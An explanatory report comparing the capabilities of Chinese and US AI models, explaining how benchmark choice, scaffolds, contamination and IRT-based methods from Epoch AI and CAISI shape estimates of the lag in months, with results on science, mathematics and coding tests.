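# How far Chinese AI models trail US models, by type of task

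## The models being compared and the claim in dispute

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text and often on images and video. The US models have generally been ahead, and observers place the Chinese ones anywhere from almost level to two years behind. Much of the disagreement comes from people relying on different tests. Developers and outside testers grade models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, and the gap on one benchmark can be a poor guide to the gap on another.

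ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports scores that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI gave for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 65.7% to 58.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model works by typing commands into a computer. It lost by 38.1% to 68.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which covers scientific work in the same kind of setting. Both tests involve many steps and the use of tools, so the distinction between exam questions and practical work can't by itself explain why Kimi led on one and trailed on the other.

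### The belief

The usual account of the gap is that Chinese developers catch up quickly on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but slowly on long tasks, tool use and real software projects. Some versions also include video generation among the slower areas.

In June 2026, Wang Lingyi judged in the Huxiu essay *别再问追没追上* (roughly, "Stop asking whether they've caught up") that the leading Chinese models came close to their US rivals on single questions, short coding jobs and work in Chinese. They fell behind on jobs that meant changing many files, calling several tools in turn or running for hours. Wang attributed the difference more to reliability than to cleverness, and estimated that Chinese models would need another one to two years to catch up on complex, long-running programming.

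Wang relied mainly on download counts and on what users wrote on Reddit, GitHub and similar sites, with benchmarks as a supplement. The user reports are good evidence of what goes wrong in daily use but much weaker evidence of the size of a national gap, because many of the users were running small Qwen models on their own machines and comparing them with the largest US models on company servers. One user tried a job that Claude Opus had already finished, using a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory and a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights). The model lost track of which directory it was in. When the user gave it room for four times as much text, it finished the job in one attempt. The essay also predates Kimi K3, released the following month, and every Chinese flagship since.

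Wang rejected the common belief for video and said this was the field where China was closest to catching up. Wang thought the Chinese video models Kling and Seedance were much closer to Google's Veo 3 and Runway's Gen-4 than Chinese language models were to US ones, and that they trailed mostly on long professional footage, built-in sound and consistency between shots. The common belief therefore combines several claims, and people who accept one may reject another.

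If the claim is right, the gap on any given date should be small on exam-style tests and large on multi-step ones when the same models are compared, preferably by the same testers. A Chinese model that ties with the best US model on a long coding job but trails badly on a hard exam is evidence against the claim.

### The developers

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, became famous worldwide in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The company competes hard on price. In September 2026, it priced a new model so low that shares in several Chinese rivals plummeted in Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was founded in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu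 AI, makes the GLM models and developed some of them with Tsinghua University.

Alibaba, an e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models, the most downloaded open-weight family in the world according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs Doubao, the most popular chatbot in China, and makes the Seedance video models. Kuaishou, a short-video platform, makes Kling.

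On the US side, Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its top tier consists of Mythos, which is available only to selected users, and Fable, which is the same class of model with safeguards for general use. Anthropic recommends a third line, Opus, for most everyday work. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, and currently sells a flagship model called Astra and a cheaper one called Sol. Google makes the Gemini models and the Veo video generator.

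### Release dates and access

Anyone may download the trained parameters of an *open-weight* model and run it on their own hardware. A *closed* model stays on servers that the developer or its partners control, and customers use it through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model.

Most of the dates below come from DeepSeek's dated list of its own releases (DeepSeek, 2026) and from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, whose public database lists models' release dates and terms of access. Dates for later models come from announcements and news reports.

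| Release | Model | Developer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | Open-weight |
| 28 April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba (China) | Open-weight |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot (China) | Open-weight |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | Closed |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | Closed |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google (US) | Closed |
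| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | Open-weight |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic (US) | Closed |
| 11 February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai (China) | Open-weight |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google (US) | Closed |
| Early April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic (US) | Closed, selected users only |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | Open-weight |
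| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI (US) | Closed |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 Preview | DeepSeek (China) | Open-weight |
| About June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | Open-weight |
| By mid-July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic (US) | Closed |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | Open-weight, weights in late July |
| 2 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba (China) | Open-weight, weights within a week |
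| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | Closed |
| 17 October 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | DeepSeek (China) | Open-weight |
| 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | Open-weight, weights on 4 November |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | Closed |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba (China) | Closed |
| November or early December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI (US) | Closed |

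Some of these dates are less exact than they look. The date for GLM-5.2 is based on a passing remark in *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* that the model was a month old when K3 appeared. Fable 5 was out by 16 July, when Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, described it as the most advanced model widely available. The entry for GPT-6.2 Astra is an inference. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the model with Fable 5.2, so it must have come out after Fable 5.2. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives 23 October and 4 November, while ITHome gives the following day in each case, presumably because of the time difference with Beijing.

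"Release" can also refer to several different dates. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for about twelve days before it published the weights. When developers release a new model every few weeks, the choice of date can change which models are compared.

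### Kinds of test

A *static benchmark* works like a written exam. The model answers each question once, and the grader checks the answer against a key. A prominent example is Humanity's Last Exam, which has thousands of questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities.

In an *agentic benchmark*, the model takes many steps with tools such as a terminal or a web browser, and is graded mainly on the result. In SWE-bench Verified, for instance, the model has to find and fix real errors in open-source software. The two kinds of benchmark overlap. Moonshot reports two scores for K3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, one under reasoning and knowledge and one, with tools switched on, under agentic tasks.

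A model needs a *scaffold* to open files or run commands. The scaffold, which some developers call a harness, is the software that passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. An agentic score therefore depends partly on the scaffold. Wang collected bug reports that illustrate this. In one, the software between a Qwen3 model and its tool cut the number 50306 down to 503. In another, a Qwen model wrote a correct request and the software failed to pick it up. In both cases, a user would see a failed task and might well blame the model.

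Scaffolds also complicate published comparisons. According to the notes to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI ran K3 on DeepSWE, a coding test, in its own Kimi Code scaffold. It took most of the rival scores from the test's official leaderboard, where K3 had run in a different scaffold. This may be defensible, since customers will often use a model in its maker's scaffold, but the figures compare combinations of model and scaffold rather than models alone.

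*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or close copies of them. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on text from all over the web. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out, which inflates its score. Repeatedly tuning a model to do better on a public test can have a similar effect, even if the developer never copies a question into the training data.

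The remedy for both is a *held-out benchmark*, whose tasks are unpublished so that developers can't train on them. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* describes how Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, recently rebuilt its main index so that developers can't access most of the test. However, keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes.

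A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models from both countries get nearly everything right, so a tie no longer shows that they are equally able. This matters for the claim in dispute because a trailing model can seem to have caught up on a saturated benchmark even if it is still less capable. Older exam-style tests are especially likely to be saturated.

### Open versus closed, China versus the US

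News reports often describe the contest as one between Chinese open-weight models and US closed ones. This is reasonable shorthand, since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the best US models are all closed. But "open" and "closed" describe how people may obtain a model, not who made it, and some important models are Chinese and closed or American and open-weight.

OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, and Google released another, Gemma 4, in April 2026, but neither was its maker's best model. Meta, once the leading US developer of open-weight models, offers Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only through an API. The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model at about the same time as Moonshot published those of K3.1 Pro. Large 4 belongs in a comparison of open and closed models, but not in one of Chinese and American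 models.

Alibaba is the hardest case because it publishes some models' weights and keeps others closed. It released Qwen3 under a permissive licence in April 2025, then kept Qwen3-Max closed that September. By spring 2026 closed releases had become routine, and AI Central described three within three days. In August 2026 Alibaba published weights for Qwen3.8-Max, its first open-weight Max model, though *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that the downloadable version handles only text. In November it kept Qwen4-Max closed, and the first open-weight Qwen4 model to follow was far smaller. Alibaba says Qwen4-Max outperforms Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests. If that is right, the best Chinese coding model is now a closed one, and anyone who compares only downloadable models will overstate the Chinese lag.

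Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months in early 2026. This estimate compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country. It approximates the gap between Chinese and US models only while Chinese companies make the best open-weight models and publish the weights of their best work.

Restricted access complicates the comparison on the US side. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected users in April 2026, months before the public could use anything comparable. *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that Anthropic's safeguards often redirect Fable 5.2 users' questions on certain cybersecurity and biology topics to a weaker Claude model. A Chinese model that matches what the US public can use may therefore still trail what US companies have built. The difference is likely to be greatest in cyber operations, where the restrictions are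 tightest.

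## How a lag in months is calculated

A Chinese model is eight months behind if a US developer first released an equally able model eight months before it. This is the *backward-looking* lag, which is what "lag" on its own means in this report. Analysts calculate it by choosing tests, estimating each model's ability from the results, finding when a US model first matched the Chinese model's ability, and subtracting that date from the Chinese model's release date. Each step involves judgement, and estimates of the lag for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, range from two months to more than eight.

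Two organisations, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), publish fairly detailed calculations. CAISI is a US government body that tests AI models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### From test results to an ability score

CAISI and Epoch both use versions of *item response theory* (IRT), a method that comes from human exams. Averaging percentages would be crude, because tests differ in difficulty and models rarely take all the same ones. IRT instead estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. A model gets a high ability score if it solves tasks that most models fail, and a task gets a high difficulty score if only the most able models solve it. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models took overlapping sets of tests to link them.

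CAISI (2026) uses the simplest form of the theory, which has one formula:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

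The formula is easier to interpret using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 90% chance is odds of 9. Adding one unit to θ multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every task, easy or hard. CAISI rescales ability so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in odds, as in chess Elo ratings.

Epoch fits a related formula to each benchmark's overall score instead of to single tasks:

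expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The extra term, α (alpha), is a slope that Epoch estimates separately for each benchmark. The steeper the slope, the narrower the range of ability over which scores climb from near zero to near perfect. CAISI's formula has no such term, so it treats every task as equally good at distinguishing strong models from weak ones. Epoch's fit produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them, in different units from CAISI's points.

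An ability estimate is less certain when it is based on fewer results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) estimated Kimi K3's ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, the only one with K3 scores that could be used in the formula. The estimate had a wider margin of error than any other model's.

### From an ability score to a date

The next step requires a choice, because a follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's releases. For example, DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, scores 139.7 in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. That is between the scores of OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6) and o1 (142.7). R1's lag is 4.3 months if counted from the release of o1-mini and 1.1 months if counted from that of o1.

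One way to calculate the lag is to fit a straight line through the scores of the US models that set records and find the date on which the line crosses R1's score. Epoch's line crosses it in mid-November 2024, which gives a lag of 2.2 months.

In its comparison of the two countries, which runs to December 2025, Epoch AI matched models directly. For each day, it took the Chinese model with the highest ECI score so far, found the most recent US leader that this model had equalled or beaten, and recorded the time since that US model's release. Scores within one point of each other counted as equal. The lag therefore grows by a day for every day without a better Chinese model, and falls when one arrives. Since Chinese models are closest to the US frontier on the day they come out, the average lag over all days is higher than the average over release days.

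By this method, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. GPT-4 topped the index for an unusually long time, roughly a year according to Epoch AI, and no model since has led for much more than three months.

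The estimated lag depends on the rule for calling two models equal. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months in early 2026. It recalculated its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. This rule favors the trailing model. Requiring the open model's central score to be strictly higher would have raised the estimate to six months.

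Trend lines are less sensitive to these accidents, but they assume steady progress. CAISI fits its lines only to models from o1 onwards, because that is when the leading models began to reason at length before answering. Epoch's data support this choice. The US frontier rose by about 6 ECI points a year before reasoning models and about 14 a year after them, so a single line fitted across both periods would match neither rate.

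In late 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cited Epoch for a six-to-seven-month "gap in intelligence" between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This appears to be a misreading. The figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which estimates how far open models trail closed ones on a version of the ECI that covers only cybersecurity. On that version, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model and matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which were older than Opus 5.5. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also give the figure as one for cybersecurity.

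### How long the follower will need

A *forward-looking* lag is how long the follower is expected to take to reach the leader's present ability. One example is Wang's estimate in Huxiu that Chinese models needed another one to two years on complex programming. News reports often put the two kinds of lag side by side. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* noted in June 2026 that a model comparable to GLM-5.2 had come out in the West about four months earlier. It also quoted Elon Musk's expectation that China would match the June 2026 frontier by early 2027, at least half a year away.

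The two lags are equal only if the follower now improves as fast as the leader did over the same range of scores. In late April 2026, the best US model in Epoch's data, GPT-5.5 Pro, was 10.7 points ahead of the best Chinese one, Kimi K2.6. At the US pace of 14 points a year, China would have needed nine months to close that gap. But the best Chinese score had risen by only about 9 points a year between R1 and K2.6, and at that pace China would have needed 14 months. Including Kimi K3, which came out in July, raises the Chinese pace since R1 to about 12 points a year. Because one release can change the forecast this much, it isn't reliable to the nearest month.

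A safer method is to measure how long Chinese models have taken to catch up in the past. The table pairs each of six US models that set ECI records with the first Chinese model to score at least as high, using the central scores in Epoch's September data.

| US model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
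| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 7.2 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 5.3 |

Chinese models seem to have caught up faster since the o3 row, but two things weaken the evidence. Some matches are by less than a point, while Epoch's margins of error are typically around two points either way. The table also leaves out US leads that Chinese models had not yet closed. No Chinese model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro by 1 September 2026, almost six months after its release, so the next row would show a longer lag than the last one.

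### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro soon after DeepSeek released it on 24 April 2026. It ran the model on servers it rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommends, and checked the installation by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on one of the tests. On the agentic tests, it gave models the same simple scaffold and controlled how much text they could read and write. CAISI also committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them to suit the result.

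The nine tests cover five domains. Scores are percentages.

| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
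| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | none | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Ability score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of hacking puzzles, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of them. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished benchmark, in which the model rewrites programs in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are not public either, although a few outside companies may have seen them.

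CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight in the ability score, and each test equal weight within its domain. The fit used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, including some not in the table.

V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a difference of 460 points. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a given task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and 61% of the time on a harder task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten. If the errors in the two ability scores are independent, the true multiple is probably between 11 and 18.

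CAISI calculated the lag from GPT-5, rather than directly from GPT-5.5. It judged V4 Pro to be about as able as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, so the lag was about eight months. But on the tests in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

The table partly reconciles these. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and trailed it by one point on GPQA Diamond and five on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek's claim of near-parity with Opus 4.6 is believable on those six tests. On the other three, none of which DeepSeek's report included, V4 Pro trailed by 14 to 17 points. These larger gaps aren't confined to practical work, since PortBench and the hacking puzzles are agentic but ARC-AGI-2 consists of self-contained puzzles.

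Other analysts' figures for V4 Pro differ just as much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches V4 Pro to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the earliest closed model with the same score on Artificial Analysis's general index, which gives a lag of 2.2 months. Epoch's September data give V4 Pro 149.2 points, within a point of GPT-5, so the lag is 8.5 months by Epoch's matching rule and about nine by its trend line. GPT-5 Pro, released two months after GPT-5, scores 1.05 points more than V4 Pro, so a slightly looser definition of "equal" would have cut the lag to six and a half months.

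The choice of tests seems to affect the calculated lag more than the matching rule does. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, whose analysis Hindustan Times reported, found that Chinese models trailed by about four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones.

CAISI also compared the cost of V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, which it chose as the most cost-competitive US model of similar ability. It counted only tasks that both models had solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The eight-month lag behind a much more expensive model would have mattered little to a buyer choosing between these two.

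### Percentage points and odds

Subtracting one percentage from another, as people often do with tables like CAISI's, gives a misleading picture of the gap because a point is worth more near the top of the scale. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's failures, while going from 90% to 95% removes half. Converting the scores to odds accounts for this. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives GPT-5.5's and V4 Pro's scores to one decimal place, which is precise enough for the conversion.

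| Test | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Gap in points | GPT-5.5's odds | V4 Pro's odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 95.5% | 90.4% | 5.1 | 21.2 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81.0% | 73.6% | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| PortBench | 78.0% | 43.8% | 34.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 4.5 |

V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5.5 on the science exam than on SWE-bench Verified, the agentic test, when the gap is measured in points, but closer on SWE-bench Verified when it is measured in odds. Someone arguing that China has caught up on exams but not on coding could cite the points column, and a sceptic could cite the odds column.

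These odds ratios are weak evidence when scores are close to 100%, because odds become unstable there. When a model gets 95% right, its odds depend on the few questions it gets wrong. CAISI's standard errors imply a rough 95% range of 1 to 5 for the GPQA ratio, so the data barely rule out a tie. The ranges are about 1.1 to 2.2 for SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 to 7.7 for PortBench, so only the PortBench gap is clearly large. These ranges treat the two models' errors as independent, which isn't quite right, since both models faced the same questions.

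The mathematics tests are even worse for comparing odds. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on OTIS-AIME 2025, so its odds of a correct answer are infinite. On SMT 2025, scores of 98.7% and 95.7% give an odds ratio of 3.4, but the three-point gap amounts to fewer than two of the test's 58 problems.

PortBench scores are the share of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passes, so the 4.5 refers to the odds of passing a test case, not of producing a working program. A program that passes 78% of its test cases may be useless. CAISI's July description of SWE-bench Verified also refers to the share of test cases passed, although the May evaluation described all the scores as shares of tasks solved.

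All of these ratios are far below 14, the multiple implied by the overall ability scores. Most of the discrepancy probably arises because averaging results across easy and hard tasks shrinks the difference between the models. For example, suppose a test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, and V4 Pro's chances of success on them are 95%, 50% and 5%, for an average of 50%. If GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times better on every task, its chances are 99.6%, 93% and 43%, for an average of 79%. The ratio of the odds calculated from those averages is only about 3.7, because easy tasks leave little room for improvement and both models often fail the hard ones. The overall 14 and PortBench's 4.5 could therefore describe much the same gap.

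### Uneven ability and uneven progress

An overall ability score assumes that a model that is better at one thing is better at everything by a similar margin. Chinese models don't fit this assumption well. In December 2025 CAISI published scores for GPT-5, the model it later judged V4 Pro to resemble. V4 Pro beat those scores on all four tests that the two evaluations share: 74% to 63% on SWE-bench Verified, 90% to 87% on GPQA Diamond, 97% to 92% on OTIS-AIME and 96% to 92% on SMT. Unless CAISI's test conditions changed a good deal in between, V4 Pro must have been weaker than GPT-5 on other tests for their overall scores to be similar. The eight-month lag would then be an average of shorter lags in some subjects and longer ones in others.

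An average like this also depends on how its parts are weighted. CAISI gave each domain the same weight, so a domain with one or two tests counted as much as one with several. If it had weighted the nine tests equally instead, mathematics would have made up a third of the score rather than a fifth, and V4 Pro would have looked closer to the frontier.

Estimating the lag separately for each domain avoids the problem if each domain has enough tests. In July 2026 CAISI calculated a separate estimate for cyber skills. It found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, and matched Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber, a lag of a little over four months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models on cyber, again somewhat less than CAISI's overall figure for V4 Pro.

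The other difficulty is that the US frontier doesn't advance at a constant speed, so a larger gap in points can be a shorter lag in months. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 eleven weeks later. If a Chinese model had matched Opus 4.6 on the day GPT-5.5 came out, it would have been two and a half months behind, but the gap would have been 261 points, giving it less than a quarter of GPT-5.5's odds on any given task. V4 Pro scored only 199 points below Opus 4.6, but the US frontier had taken about six months to gain those points.

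Epoch's lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when the best Chinese model in the September data was only three or four ECI points below the best US one. US models had hardly improved in the year after GPT-4, so even this small gap put Chinese developers more than a year behind. When V4 Pro came out, it was more than 12 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, but its lag was only 8.5 months because the US frontier was moving much faster by 2026.

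## Knowledge, science and mathematics tests

Chinese models have caught up with US models on some tests with fixed answers, but on others they were far behind throughout 2026.

### Tests near their ceiling

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Specialists with doctorates wrote them, and it includes only questions that other experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The usual mathematics sets come from competitions for school students. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* rates the problems in three common sets (AIME, HMMT and OTIS Mock AIME) between 2 and 6 on a scale where 10 is the hardest problem ever set in such a competition.

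CAISI ran five science and mathematics tests for its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2. The table gives scores in percent, with standard errors.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |
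| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 97.7 ± 1.0 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 95.0 ± 3.5 |

GPT-5.5 answered eight more of the 198 GPQA questions correctly than GLM-5.2. On each of the five tests, the gap between the two models is at most twice its standard error, if the models' errors are independent. But GPT-5.5 led on all five, so there is probably a small real difference.

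These tests rank strong models poorly. Opus 4.8 beat GLM-5.2 by 19 points on CAISI's unpublished coding test but scored lower than it on GPQA, OTIS-AIME and SMT. Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2 on the coding test but also scored lower than it on SMT. Top scores are further from the maximum on FrontierScience, which uses short-answer olympiad problems, and GLM-5.2 scored lowest of the four models on it.

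Small changes to the prompt can also affect scores more than the choice of model. In the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai to ask for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, a larger difference than the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on any of those tests.

The near-equal scores show that the best Chinese models have graduate-level science knowledge and can do school-competition mathematics, even when a US government body runs the tests. Results on more recent competitions are similar. In a table that AlphaNeural reposted, GLM-5.2 scored 99.2% on AIME 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 98.3%. On the February 2026 HMMT, Qwen3.7-Max scored 97.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 96.7%. All these models came out after the competitions, so models from both countries could have seen the problems in training.

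### FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote the problems for the FrontierMath benchmark, and only 12 of them are public. A typical problem would take a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest would take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the hardest part, which has 43 problems, 41 of them private. The model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) before submitting an answer. An attempt can therefore take many steps, but it is marked like an exam.

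Scores from before and after June 2026 aren't directly comparable. Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems that month, then corrected most of the faulty ones and removed the rest.

Chinese models scored poorly on FrontierMath in late 2025, but US models also solved few Tier 4 problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 then in use, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By the following summer, Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% on the revised version and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Kimi K3 scored only about 39%, based on Epoch data reported in The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

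These percentages mean that K3 solved 16 of the 41 private problems and Fable 5 solved 36. Fable 5's odds of solving a problem were about 11 times K3's. With so few problems, the multiple could be from about 4 to 35, but even 4 would be a large gap. The analyst scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. K3's lag on FrontierMath was therefore more than seven months, compared with 5.3 months on Epoch's general index.

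Moonshot's own results showed none of this. Among the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for K3, scaling01 found no serious mathematics test. The closest were GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and MathVision, a test of mathematics with images.

OpenAI's ties to FrontierMath don't seem strong enough to explain a gap of 20 problems, though they are a reason to distrust the comparison. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to some of it, including 28 of the 48 problems in the old Tier 4. But five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved over two runs were among the 20 in that tier that OpenAI had not seen. OpenAI's access is also exclusive, so it can't explain the score of Fable 5, an Anthropic model.

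The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* warns that testers who need to keep their problems private may run Chinese models on third-party servers, some of which may run the models badly. This could have lowered the models' scores.

Developers' own scores may also not be comparable with independent ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that earlier OpenAI results may have differed from Epoch's because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different set of problems.

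In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems in the revised Tier 4 (97.6%), so this test is now saturated too.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Top models still score far below the maximum on Humanity's Last Exam, but the gaps between US and Chinese models have been much smaller than on FrontierMath. The gaps also depend on whether models can use tools such as web search. In February 2026, Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE Full* listed Kimi K2.5 at 30.1% without tools, against 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. With tools, K2.5 led by 50.2% to 45.8%.

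The June figures in AlphaNeural's table show a similar pattern. Without tools, the best Chinese model, Qwen3.7-Max, scored 41.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 49.8%. With tools, the gap was smaller, with GLM-5.2 at 54.7% and Opus 4.8 at 57.9%. Most of the US scores carry an asterisk, probably because they cover the full exam while the Chinese scores cover only the questions without images, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

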